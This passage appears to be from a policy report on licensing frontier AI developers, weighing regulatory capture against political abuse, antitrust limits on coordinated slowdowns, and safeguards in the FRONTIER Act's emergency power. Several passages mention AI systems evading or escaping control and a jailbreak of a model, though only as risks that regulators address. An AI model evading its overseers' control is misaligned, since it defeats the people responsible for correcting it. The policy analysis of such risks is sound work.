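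Capping prices, as regulators do for utilities, could weaken the companies' incentive to protect their licences. Suppose the agency sees that the three companies charge too much and caps prices so that each earns 2 a year instead of 10. Customers benefit, but the threat of losing the licence no longer deters the companies from taking the shortcut. The agency would have to rely on larger fines or more frequent inspections, which it could use without limiting the number of companies.

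### Why the same licence makes a company obedient

Suppose an official wants a company to stop its model from criticising the president's tariffs, as in Patel's example. Complying would cost the company 20 in lost customers and staff. If it believes refusing would raise the chance of non-renewal by 30 percentage points, refusing has an expected cost of 30, so it complies. The company that earns 2 a year would have an expected loss of only 6 from refusing, so it refuses.

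The official can therefore extract anything that costs the first company less than 30. If the company were certain to lose its licence, he could extract almost 100. The fear of losing its profit makes a company careful about safety, but also careful not to offend the people who renew its licence.

An official can punish a company that skips its tests for breaking a real rule, but has to invent a breach to punish a critic. Legal protections could therefore make the threat against critics less believable without weakening the threat against companies that skip tests, but only if a judge can tell a real safety failure from a pretext.

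Companies have already changed their plans when no scarce licence was at stake, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. A company whose entire business depended on a licence it had to renew would probably give in to pressure sooner.

Large debts and contracts would increase the pressure. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. That comes to roughly $414 billion, or $41 billion a year on average, which it would owe even if it lost permission to train new models. The article cites these commitments to argue that shareholders will resist any pause, and it calls for licensing before AI companies sell shares to the public. But the same commitments would make a company desperate to keep its licence, and so more likely to agree when an official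 asked for better security or a political favour.

Utility law could also give officials a new way to pressure developers. A rule against unfair discrimination could stop a licensed developer from refusing service to a competitor. But if officials interpreted the rule as a duty to serve every lawful customer for every lawful purpose, they could use it to override limits like the two that Anthropic set for the Pentagon. Legislators would have to decide whether a developer could still refuse a use it considered dangerous.

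### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, and serving all the customers costs another $10 billion however many companies share them. One company would spend $20 billion, while two companies that each trained a model would spend $30 billion between them.

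*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies. Narechania and Sitaraman cite earlier work by one of them that found machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly even under narrow economic definitions. They fear that such concentration can discourage investment and innovation and harm users.

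Another version of the argument relies on data. A company with a slightly better model offers it cheaply and attracts more users. The company uses their conversations to train a better model, which attracts still more users, until nobody can catch up. If this is right, the government should intervene early, before the company becomes powerful enough to block intervention.

Opponents of this view deny that AI is a monopoly of any kind, although it has some features of one. They can point to how quickly leaders lose their advantage. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of its competitors, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* also argues that AI markets have not "tipped" towards the largest technology companies, and lists OpenAI, Google, Meta,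 Amazon, Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral and xAI as competitors. The list covers applications and distribution as well as models, so it overstates how many companies compete at the frontier.

High training costs explain why there are few frontier developers, but they haven't kept the same company in front. The evidence so far fits a small group of close rivals better than a natural monopoly. That could change if self-improving AI gives one company a lasting lead.

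This dispute affects how much harm a limit on licences would do. If the market can support only three companies, a limit of three excludes hardly anyone, and the main problem is preventing those three from overcharging. If it could support ten, the government would be creating an oligopoly that it then had to regulate, and the public would lose seven competitors and whatever they might have discovered. Supporters of the limit might still accept that loss to make inspection easier, but they couldn't defend the limit by saying that concentration was inevitable.

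### The charge that it would be a cartel

Brookings called a licence "inherently an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". David Sacks made much the same criticism of Amodei's November proposal. He wrote that "big labs can absorb" its fixed costs, but that the approach would not work for the many companies that build small custom models.

If a rule costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends half.

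Sacks also alleged that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted to regulate every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Frontier models take around 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean article that reports his claim. Sacks presumed that a start-up that only adapted a free model above that threshold would fall under the same rules. If his account of the lobbying is accurate, this is a good objection to the threshold. A legislature could answer it by setting a higher threshold and exempting companies that only adapt models.

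According to Fortune, Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". An ordinary safety rule can burden large companies and exempt small ones, but oligopoly licensing can't, because it would keep out even a new company with perfect safety practices until the agency had a licence available.

The companies have asked for freedom to coordinate, though not for a fixed number of licences. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic urged regulators to issue guidance on what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. In September 2026 Amodei went further and asked for a waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). A few days later,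 Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported an attempt to put an exemption into law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Antitrust officials from both parties doubted that the companies needed an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the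 AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

These officials' view of technical cooperation is well supported, since a 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that they can share information about cyber threats. But the statement doesn't necessarily cover an agreement about how fast to develop AI or when to release it, as Mondaq notes, and that is the agreement most relevant to a race.

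Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law should treat an agreement between developers to slow down. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the dispute, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only then at its purpose. He thought developers would have been legally safer if they had agreed on safety procedures and let any delay follow from them. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, replied that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law should protect the agreement.

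Cooperation can also make products worse. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing, after they had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems, not to do better than the law required. Three licensed AI developers could similarly agree never to exceed the conditions of their licences, and there would be no fourth company to put pressure on them by doing more.

Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They say the coordination began in July and makes their subscriptions less valuable. Part of their evidence is a statement about "intense competitive pressure", which comes from the employees' open letter, not from an agreement between the companies. Altman has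 said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law before it begins work on safety, which is close to Sacks's view that companies can slow down on their own.

Oligopoly licensing would solve part of this legal problem. If Congress limits the pace of development, the companies don't need an agreement that a court could strike down. Elected legislators would also set the limit in public, which is better than executives setting it in private. But the economic effect on customers could be the same as a cartel's, and the government would be helping to keep out new competitors.

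### Whether officials could keep everyone else out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a government could enforce such a ban for long. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argue as follows:

1. Hardware and training methods keep improving, so the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling.
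2. Eventually too many people will be able to afford it for officials to police them all.
3. Unless everyone complies voluntarily, the government will need extraordinary powers to enforce the ban.
4. Licensing therefore delays the spread of a dangerous capability by a few years at most, and it concentrates the industry in the meantime.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to produce this year and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. It would cost about $37 million after three years and about $4 million after five. If better methods caused the whole fall, producing it after five years would take about 120 chips instead of the 29,000 in the earlier example. Inspectors might never notice a data centre that small, even if they could easily find the original.

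Supporters can reply that a few years may be enough, and Amodei hopes for only one or two. Licensing would also continue to cover the newest and most powerful systems, which remain expensive. If these are the most likely to escape control, inspecting a few large sites protects the public from the worst danger even as older capabilities spread.

But the agency would still have to choose a threshold. If it keeps the threshold fixed, more companies will be able to cross it each year while the number of licences stays at three, so the ban will restrict more companies and become harder to enforce. If it raises the threshold as technology improves, it will have fewer companies to police, but unlicensed developers will be allowed to build systems that it considered too dangerous a few years before. Oligopoly licensing is therefore most plausible as a temporary measure, but the licence holders would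 have a strong incentive to lobby for its renewal.

An agency that wanted to supervise frontier models would probably ban open ones early on, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back or control what others do with them. Universities and small companies would then lose the chance to study and adapt the best systems independently. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which would give them a commercial interest in a ban.

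Safety advocates answer that people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. That is a reason to restrict models that would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, but it doesn't explain why only three companies should be allowed to train one. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to publish their models.

### How many companies an autocrat would have to control

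Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed licensing mainly because it would concentrate power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he criticised *Frontier AI Regulation* and noted that many of its contributors had connections to OpenAI or Google. He warned against "a cure which is worse than the disease". If only a few companies are allowed to build the most powerful AI, everyone else depends on what those companies choose to offer and what the government lets them offer.

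A supporter of licensing could answer that a few companies already dominate the frontier and that a licence would at least make them accountable to an elected government. This is a reasonable reply when the danger comes from the companies, but it doesn't address the fear that the government will use the companies against the public.

The number of developers matters more for some of a would-be autocrat's aims than for others. To control what every leading AI system tells people, he needs all the developers to obey, since the public can turn to any that refuse. He needs only one to obey if he wants an AI system to run his surveillance.

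Suppose there are 20 licensed companies, each with a 50% chance of giving in to an illegal demand. With only three, each licence is worth more, so the chance rises to 80%. In a single national project, where the government can replace the managers, it is 95%. If each decides independently, the results are:

| Design | Chance that all give in | Chance that at least one gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 licensed companies | About one in a million | Almost 100% |
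| Three licensed companies | 51% | 99% |
| One national project | 95% | 95% |

Having many developers protects very well against censorship but hardly at all against an official who needs only one willing supplier. The Pentagon found one in OpenAI within hours of acting against Anthropic. Only a law that binds the government can prevent that kind of abuse, however many developers there are.

Companies would not decide independently. After one company lost its licence for refusing, the others would be more likely to obey, so the chance that all 20 obey is much higher than one in a million. But three companies could agree to refuse together more easily than 20 could, although each would be tempted to obey and take the others' business.

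A national project is the most concentrated option. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that might eventually carry out most or all of the largest training runs. Private developers could join it or work on smaller models outside it. The paper acknowledges that this would reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" and would be more bureaucratic than a market. If the allies had a real veto, an American president would need the cooperation of foreign governments to abuse the project. Neither a purely national project nor a set of American licences would have that safeguard. Allies that contributed only money and chips would offer little protection.

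Public ownership is compatible with having more than one AI project. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that democratic oversight could make the most important models more open and more responsive to the public than to shareholders. It notes that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. A public laboratory that competes with private developers adds another place where someone might refuse an improper order, but if it replaces those developers, whoever controls the government also controls the only frontier developer.

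## Limiting what the regulator can do

A law that lets officials stop a frontier developer can also specify for what reasons they may do so, what evidence they need, how quickly they can act and who must agree. Some of these limits mainly prevent political abuse and others mainly prevent capture.

### Naming the dangers and publishing the standard

A closed list of risks lets officials block a model only for dangers that the law names. This protects mainly against abuse. An official who dislikes a model's answers about tariffs can't give that as his reason for blocking it. He has to claim one of the listed dangers, and people can then ask for evidence.

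The list fails if officials can stretch one of its terms. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, counts a model "evading control of such developer or a user of such model" as a possible source of catastrophic risk. The risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, so criticism of tariffs would not qualify. But an official might argue that a model that refuses a soldier's order evades its user's control, and that the refusal could lead to more than 50 deaths. The D.C. Circuit has already read "manipulate" about as broadly in Anthropic's case. Congress could prevent this by stating that refusing a task is not evasion. If most blocking orders rely on the vaguest item on the list, officials are probably stretching it.

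A list can also omit a danger that nobody foresaw, or define its targets in a way that soon becomes obsolete. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs. A few months after California's governor vetoed the bill, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, though they accept that this gives more power to unelected officials. Congress could let the agency adjust technical thresholds but keep control of the list of dangers.

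A published standard sets out what a model must do to pass. It works against both capture and abuse, because an official who wants to help a friend or hurt a critic has to depart from a text that everyone can read. The most common problem is that the text goes out of date. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly seen this with its own safety policy, where rigid requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. An agency should therefore revise its standard regularly, but not for a model that is already under review. Outsiders can suspect favouritism when two models with similar test results get different decisions.

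### What silence should mean

A deadline stops officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but the law must also specify what happens if they miss it. If the model is then approved automatically, as in OpenAI's blueprint, an understaffed agency fails to protect the public, and a captured agency can help a company by not reviewing its model. If the model is refused automatically, an abusive official can block a critic's model by doing nothing, and a court has no decision to examine.

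American law uses both rules. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, then can go ahead unless officials intervene. A new drug can't go on sale until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In 2016, Congress switched from one rule to the other for new chemicals. Until then, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. Critics said that chemicals were reaching the market without a proper review, so Congress required the agency to decide on each one. A backlog followed, and manufacturers complained about the delays.

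Whether the regulator's silence should mean approval or refusal depends on how risky the AI model is. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting for a proper decision costs $300 million and a disaster would cost $100 billion. If an unreviewed model has a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster, the expected damage is $100 million, so silence should mean approval. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $5 billion, so silence should mean refusal. The expected damage equals the cost of waiting when the chance is 0.3%.

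The law could therefore make the default depend on what an outside assessor has found:

| Assessor's finding at the deadline | What happens if officials say nothing |
|---|---|
| The model passed | The developer can release it |
| The model failed | The block continues for 30 days, and then only a court can extend it |
| The tests are unfinished | The assessor gets one extension of 30 days, and then a court decides |

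An official could no longer block a safe model by doing nothing, and an overworked agency would not accidentally approve a model that had failed its assessment. The last row is the weak point, because an official might press the assessor to leave its work unfinished, and a developer that expected to fail might withhold records to win more time or a court hearing. The review deadline should be paused while the developer owes the assessor information. If the agency publishes how long each review takes, outsiders can see whether one company always waits longer than its rivals.

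### Reasons, appeals and judges

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) already lets companies challenge the final decisions of most federal agencies. A court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important problem or contradicted its own evidence. The agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time and can't offer new ones in court.

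Written reasons protect mainly against abuse, since a judge can compare them with the evidence. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let the Commerce Department add a citizenship question to the census, because the department's stated reason appeared contrived. Appeals do less to prevent capture, because when an agency is too lenient, the companies have no reason to appeal, and members of the public often can't show the personal injury that federal courts require.

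Review under the APA has several gaps that matter for AI:

- Judges usually defer to an agency's scientific predictions. Since 2024 they have decided for themselves what a statute means, which helps a developer in an argument about the word "control" but not in one about a test score.
- Congress exempted export controls from this kind of review, so Anthropic could not have used the APA against the June order that took Fable 5 offline.
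- The APA does not cover the president's own decisions.
- An informal request, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, is not a final decision.

A court can order an agency to act if it delays unreasonably, but such cases are slow and judges allow agencies a lot of time. If the agency's reasons could apply to any model, or officials wrote them after making the decision, that suggests the safeguard is failing.

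### When blocking a model restricts speech

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed that publication would harm national security.

An order that blocks an AI model is a prior restraint only if releasing the model counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether it does. To argue that it does, developers can cite a 1990s dispute in which the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the program's source code was speech. It found the licensing rules unlawful because they gave officials too much discretion, set no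 firm deadline and did not let applicants go to court. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide.

The government can point to a 2001 case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, in which an appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but allowed the government to restrict the program because of what it did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida also declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

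These cases suggest that the government could probably defend an order against a model that breaks into computers, because the order concerns what the model does. It would have a much harder time defending an order against a model that calls the president's tariffs misguided. A ban on "manipulative" models would fall somewhere between the two.

If courts treated approval of a model as a licence to speak, Congress would have to meet the conditions that the Supreme Court set for film censors in 1965. The censor has to prove its case to a judge, any ban before the ruling must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly.

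The First Amendment also forbids retaliation, whether or not a model counts as speech. Judge Lin relied on this protection when she ruled for Anthropic. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing someone for their views. A developer could use that ruling if an official threatened its verifier or cloud supplier, but only if it found out about the threat.

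### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

Congress has traditionally shielded some regulators from political pressure by putting several commissioners in charge for fixed terms. The president could dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection for most such agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and a federal district court ordered her reinstatement. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The ruling overturned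 a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal without cause.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the commission uses executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it. This keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". In her dissent, which Ballotpedia also quotes, Justice Sotomayor argued that the Constitution's text and history let Congress limit the grounds for dismissal.

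The ruling probably applies to any commission that can sue, issue binding rules or decide cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Congress could still create an AI commission whose members serve seven-year terms, but the president could immediately dismiss them for approving a critic's model.

Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) describes what the Court left open. Some of these exceptions could be useful in an AI law:

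| Body | Can the president dismiss its head at will? | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Commission that blocks or licenses models | Almost certainly | Make the decisions, under other safeguards |
| Office that only tests models and publishes results | Perhaps not, if it uses no executive power | Assess models |
| Specialised court, like the Tax Court | The Court did not decide | Hear appeals |
| Agency that belongs to Congress | Perhaps not | Audit the regulator |
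| Ordinary federal court | No, because its judges serve for life | Approve or overturn a block |

An agency that belongs to Congress could not issue the blocking orders itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't give executive power to an officer it can remove. The Federal Reserve is not a model to copy either, because a new AI agency would lack its history. When the Court left a Federal Reserve governor in office in a companion case, it stressed the central bank's "unique historical status and role", according to Gibson Dunn.

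For people who fear capture more than abuse, the advantage of presidential control is that voters know whom to blame if an agency favours the companies, whereas few people could name a member of an independent commission. The disadvantage is that rules may change sharply with each administration.

Secure funding can help an agency stay independent. An agency funded by fees that the law sets by formula does not have to please the White House or Congress every year, and it can pay enough to keep its experts from leaving for the companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But a president who can dismiss the agency's head can put pressure on the agency without cutting its budget. Posts left vacant after an unwelcome finding are a sign that someone is weakening the agency.

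### More than one signature

A law can require several bodies to agree before anyone blocks a model. This makes abuse harder but also makes justified orders slower. Suppose each body has a 50% chance of going along with an abusive order and a 90% chance of supporting a justified one, and that they decide independently:

| Bodies that must agree | Abusive orders that get through | Justified orders that get through |
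|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |

The improvement depends on the three bodies being independent. If the president can dismiss all three heads, they may all obey him, and the chance of abuse stays near 50%. After *Slaughter*, at least one of the signatures should come from outside the executive branch. A judge is the obvious choice. But a secret court once approved the bulk collection of phone records, so the developer should be able to argue its side at the hearing. If the bodies never disagree, their separate approvals are probably a formality.

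Requiring several bodies to agree before a model can be blocked does not protect against capture, since a company needs to win over only one of them. Lawmakers more worried about capture would require several bodies to agree before a model could be released, but each body could then hold up a critic's model.

### Staff who move between the regulator and the companies

Cooling-off rules make officials wait before they take a job with a company they regulated. The rules are meant to reduce capture, since an official who hopes to join a developer next year may not want to annoy it now. Federal law forbids some senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but it generally doesn't stop a company from hiring them to advise on how to handle the agency.

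A stricter rule would make recruiting harder. Suppose an expert earns $200,000 in government and could earn $1 million at a developer. A two-year ban on joining the industry could cost her up to $1.6 million if she kept earning her government salary during that time, so she might decline the government job. The agency could pay part of the difference during the waiting period. The payments would be large for each person but small compared with the damage that a captured regulator could allow.

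Officials can also use industry ties as a pretext for excluding someone, and CAISI reportedly lost a new director over such ties in April. A fixed rule that applies equally to former employees of every developer leaves less room for such decisions. One sign of failure is that officials who approved a company's models repeatedly take jobs there.

### Dates on which powers end

An expiry date makes a power lapse unless someone renews it. It can apply to a whole law or to a single order, such as a block that ends after 90 days. Expiry protects against abuse because officials have to justify the power again, perhaps to a different Congress. But it also gives companies a chance to lobby for weaker rules every time the law comes up for renewal.

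Renewing a law can become routine, but an expiry date can also force a change. Congress repeatedly extended the section of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect phone records in bulk. When the section was about to expire again in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress needed a new law and used it to end the bulk collection. The deadline helped only once the public knew about the programme. If a law is repeatedly renewed without hearings or new evidence, its expiry date has stopped working as a check.

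### People who report what they see

Whistleblower protection stops an employer from punishing staff who report a danger. Protected staff can reveal risks that a company has concealed and that a captured regulator might prefer not to look for. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but Winter and Bullock point out that it covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. An engineer on another team who noticed the same problem would have to rely on general California law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but releasing a model as dangerous as Mythos without warning would probably not have broken any law.

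Winter and Bullock support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley. It would protect anyone who tells the appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law.

The regulator's own staff also need protection if they report that a superior rewrote a test result or told them to slow down a critic's review. Federal employees already have some protection under a 1989 law, but many of their complaints go to an office whose head the president dismissed in 2025. Reporting to an agency is of little use when the agency is the problem, so a law could let staff go directly to committees of Congress, including members of the minority party. A lack of reports could mean that nothing is wrong or that everyone is afraid. Reports that appear in newspapers but not in the official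 channel suggest that staff don't trust that channel.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act puts many of these safeguards into one section. That section lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, if he finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". This report describes the bill as introduced in July, which its sponsors may still revise.

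The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary decision. He must normally warn the developer and let it fix the problem, but he can skip this if he states in writing that the danger is too close. The timetable could then run as follows:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order |
| 3 | Last day to send Congress a copy and the preliminary reasons |
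| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide, if he received the request on day 10 |
| 44 | The secretary issues a final order |
| 134 | The final order expires unless he renews it |

A provisional order ends by day 45 if the secretary issues no final order, and he can't replace it with another unless the facts have materially changed. A final order requires written findings, and the secretary must publish it, though he can redact sensitive passages. He must also say what would make him lift the order and respond within 14 days to any request to lift it. At the hearing, he must show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

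These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June, but the text has several weak points.

The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of great harm. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the secretary could claim that almost any serious risk qualifies. Congress could fix this by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period.

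The secretary needs a technical assessment only if he has published testing methods that bear on the question. This gives him an incentive not to publish any, because he then needs no assessment.

The people inside the department who could object also depend on him. He appoints the under secretary for AI security, whom he must consult but whose advice he can ignore. He can also choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

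The most serious weakness is the delay before a court can act. The bill bars court review until the secretary has issued a final order, a limit that the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office leaves out when it mentions court review. A developer that requests a hearing on the first day can cut the wait to about 37 days if the secretary decides on time. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the bill appears to provide no review of it. A 45-day block would take up more than a third of a four-month period in which a developer recovers much of a model's cost.

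The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer that accused the secretary of retaliation would be making a different claim, that he had used a valid power for an unconstitutional reason. A judge might still hear that claim, since the Supreme Court expects Congress to say so clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims. But the government could reply that the bill only postpones the claim and doesn't bar it. Congress could avoid this argument by adding a few words to the exception to cover such claims.

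Only the federal district court in Washington can hear a challenge to a final order, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit. The court must set a schedule within 10 days. It can suspend the order only if it "determines" that the order is unlawful, whereas judges can usually suspend a measure when a challenge is likely to succeed. Judge Lin used that ordinary power to stop the government's boycott of Anthropic after 27 days.

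A developer also cannot defy a final order and then defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid. Disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to 10 years in prison. The rival AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

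One clause makes the procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once over any other order with that purpose. The clause might have stopped Commerce from using export controls against Fable 5, but officials could evade it by giving another reason. Commerce's letter cited foreign military intelligence services, and a future secretary might do the same without mentioning catastrophe.

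Fathom, by contrast, wants the section to give the government more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Adding smaller powers could make abuse less damaging, because an official who can order a specific repair has less excuse for stopping a whole model.

### Limits on the government's own use of AI

All these safeguards restrict what officials can do to a developer, but they do not stop a government from misusing AI that a willing developer sells it. Amodei argues that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he proposes four limits on the state.

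He would require autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to obey courts, legislation and senior human commanders, not just whoever gives the order. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a fully automated drone army might not. A judge or legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the systems to recognise lawful authority. An off switch is easier to understand and test, but an enemy could try to steal it, and a judge may not learn of an unlawful attack in time to stop it.

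He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including for police use. This rule is simple enough for a court to enforce, although officials might claim that a weapon was not fully autonomous because someone pressed a button at the start.

Amodei's third limit would close a gap in American law that lets government agencies buy data companies have collected from their customers and analyse it in bulk. AI makes such data more revealing because it can infer details of a person's private life from millions of scattered records. Agencies would have to seek the data through the courts instead of buying it.

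Finally, he wants anyone facing government legal or regulatory action to have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. Otherwise a small company might face an agency that had used AI to read every document and prepare every argument. But the government may use a model that is too dangerous for general release, and a hacker under investigation should not gain a right to the best hacking tool. Courts could instead give defence lawyers supervised access, with the dangerous abilities blocked. Anthropic would profit if the public bought more AI to match the state, but the argument for equal access doesn't depend on which company supplies the AI.

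Winter and Bullock suggest that governments should use only "law-following" AI. Testers would measure how reliably a system refuses illegal orders, and the law would forbid officials to use systems that did badly. This would offer some protection even if every developer were willing to help officials break the law. But lawyers often disagree about what is illegal, and an AI system could refuse a lawful order in an emergency. A defence secretary would probably resist the rule, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over much the same question.

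### Building the capacity before the power

Winter and Bullock would postpone most strict rules and prepare the government to write good ones. They call this radical optionality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within 10 years.
2. Nobody knows what dangers and benefits it will bring, so detailed rules written now may be wrong and hard to repeal.
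3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight eventually.
4. A government needs years to hire experts, build secure systems and learn how to test models.
5. It should therefore start building those abilities now and impose strict rules only if they prove necessary.

The strategy is "radical" because its proponents would spend almost any amount of public money on it. They argue that a policy with a 5% chance of helping society through such a change would be worth paying for, even if it had a 95% chance of being useless. This argument is convincing for one policy with a clear benefit, but it could justify almost any project that someone linked to AI, so officials would still have to compare projects.

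Their programme includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, better security for model weights, more money and a legal basis for CAISI, and a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies. The burden on companies could be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. Such powers would be useful against an AI system that had escaped control, but the two accept other writers' warnings that a government could use control over AI to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example. They think the ability to test models well increases the risk of abuse much less than the power to shut them down does.

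One objection is that a capable agency will look for reasons to act. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials in Congress and the White House should supervise it. That helps against an overzealous agency but not against an abusive president, who could misuse the power to supervise.

The events of June also weaken the case for waiting. Officials had no new powers and little ability to test models, yet they took Fable 5 offline under an old law. With better testers, they might have learned sooner how serious the jailbreak was. But better testing alone would not have given Anthropic a deadline, written reasons or a quick appeal. If Congress waits for a crisis to write those protections, it will write them in a hurry. It could avoid this by using Winter and Bullock's own idea of conditional rules. Congress would pass a complete emergency procedure now, including its limits, and the procedure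 would take effect only when a stated danger appears.

### A retaliatory order, step by step

Suppose the head of a frontier developer tells the Senate on a Monday that the president's AI policy is reckless. On Friday the commerce secretary tries to block the company's next model. He is careful not to mention the testimony and says he fears loss of control. Under a law with all the safeguards, he would meet these obstacles:

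| Safeguard | What the secretary needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | A listed danger | He gets past it by citing loss of control |
| Published standard | A test that the model failed | He is stopped here if the model passed |
| Outside assessor | A report that supports him | He has to pressure the assessor, which may refuse or tell the press |
| Deadline | A decision in time | He can't block a model that passed by waiting |
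| Second signature | A judge's approval | He is probably stopped here if the report is weak |
| Appeal | Reasons that fit the evidence | He may lose if rivals with similar results got approval |
| Expiry | Fresh evidence after 90 days | He has to begin again |

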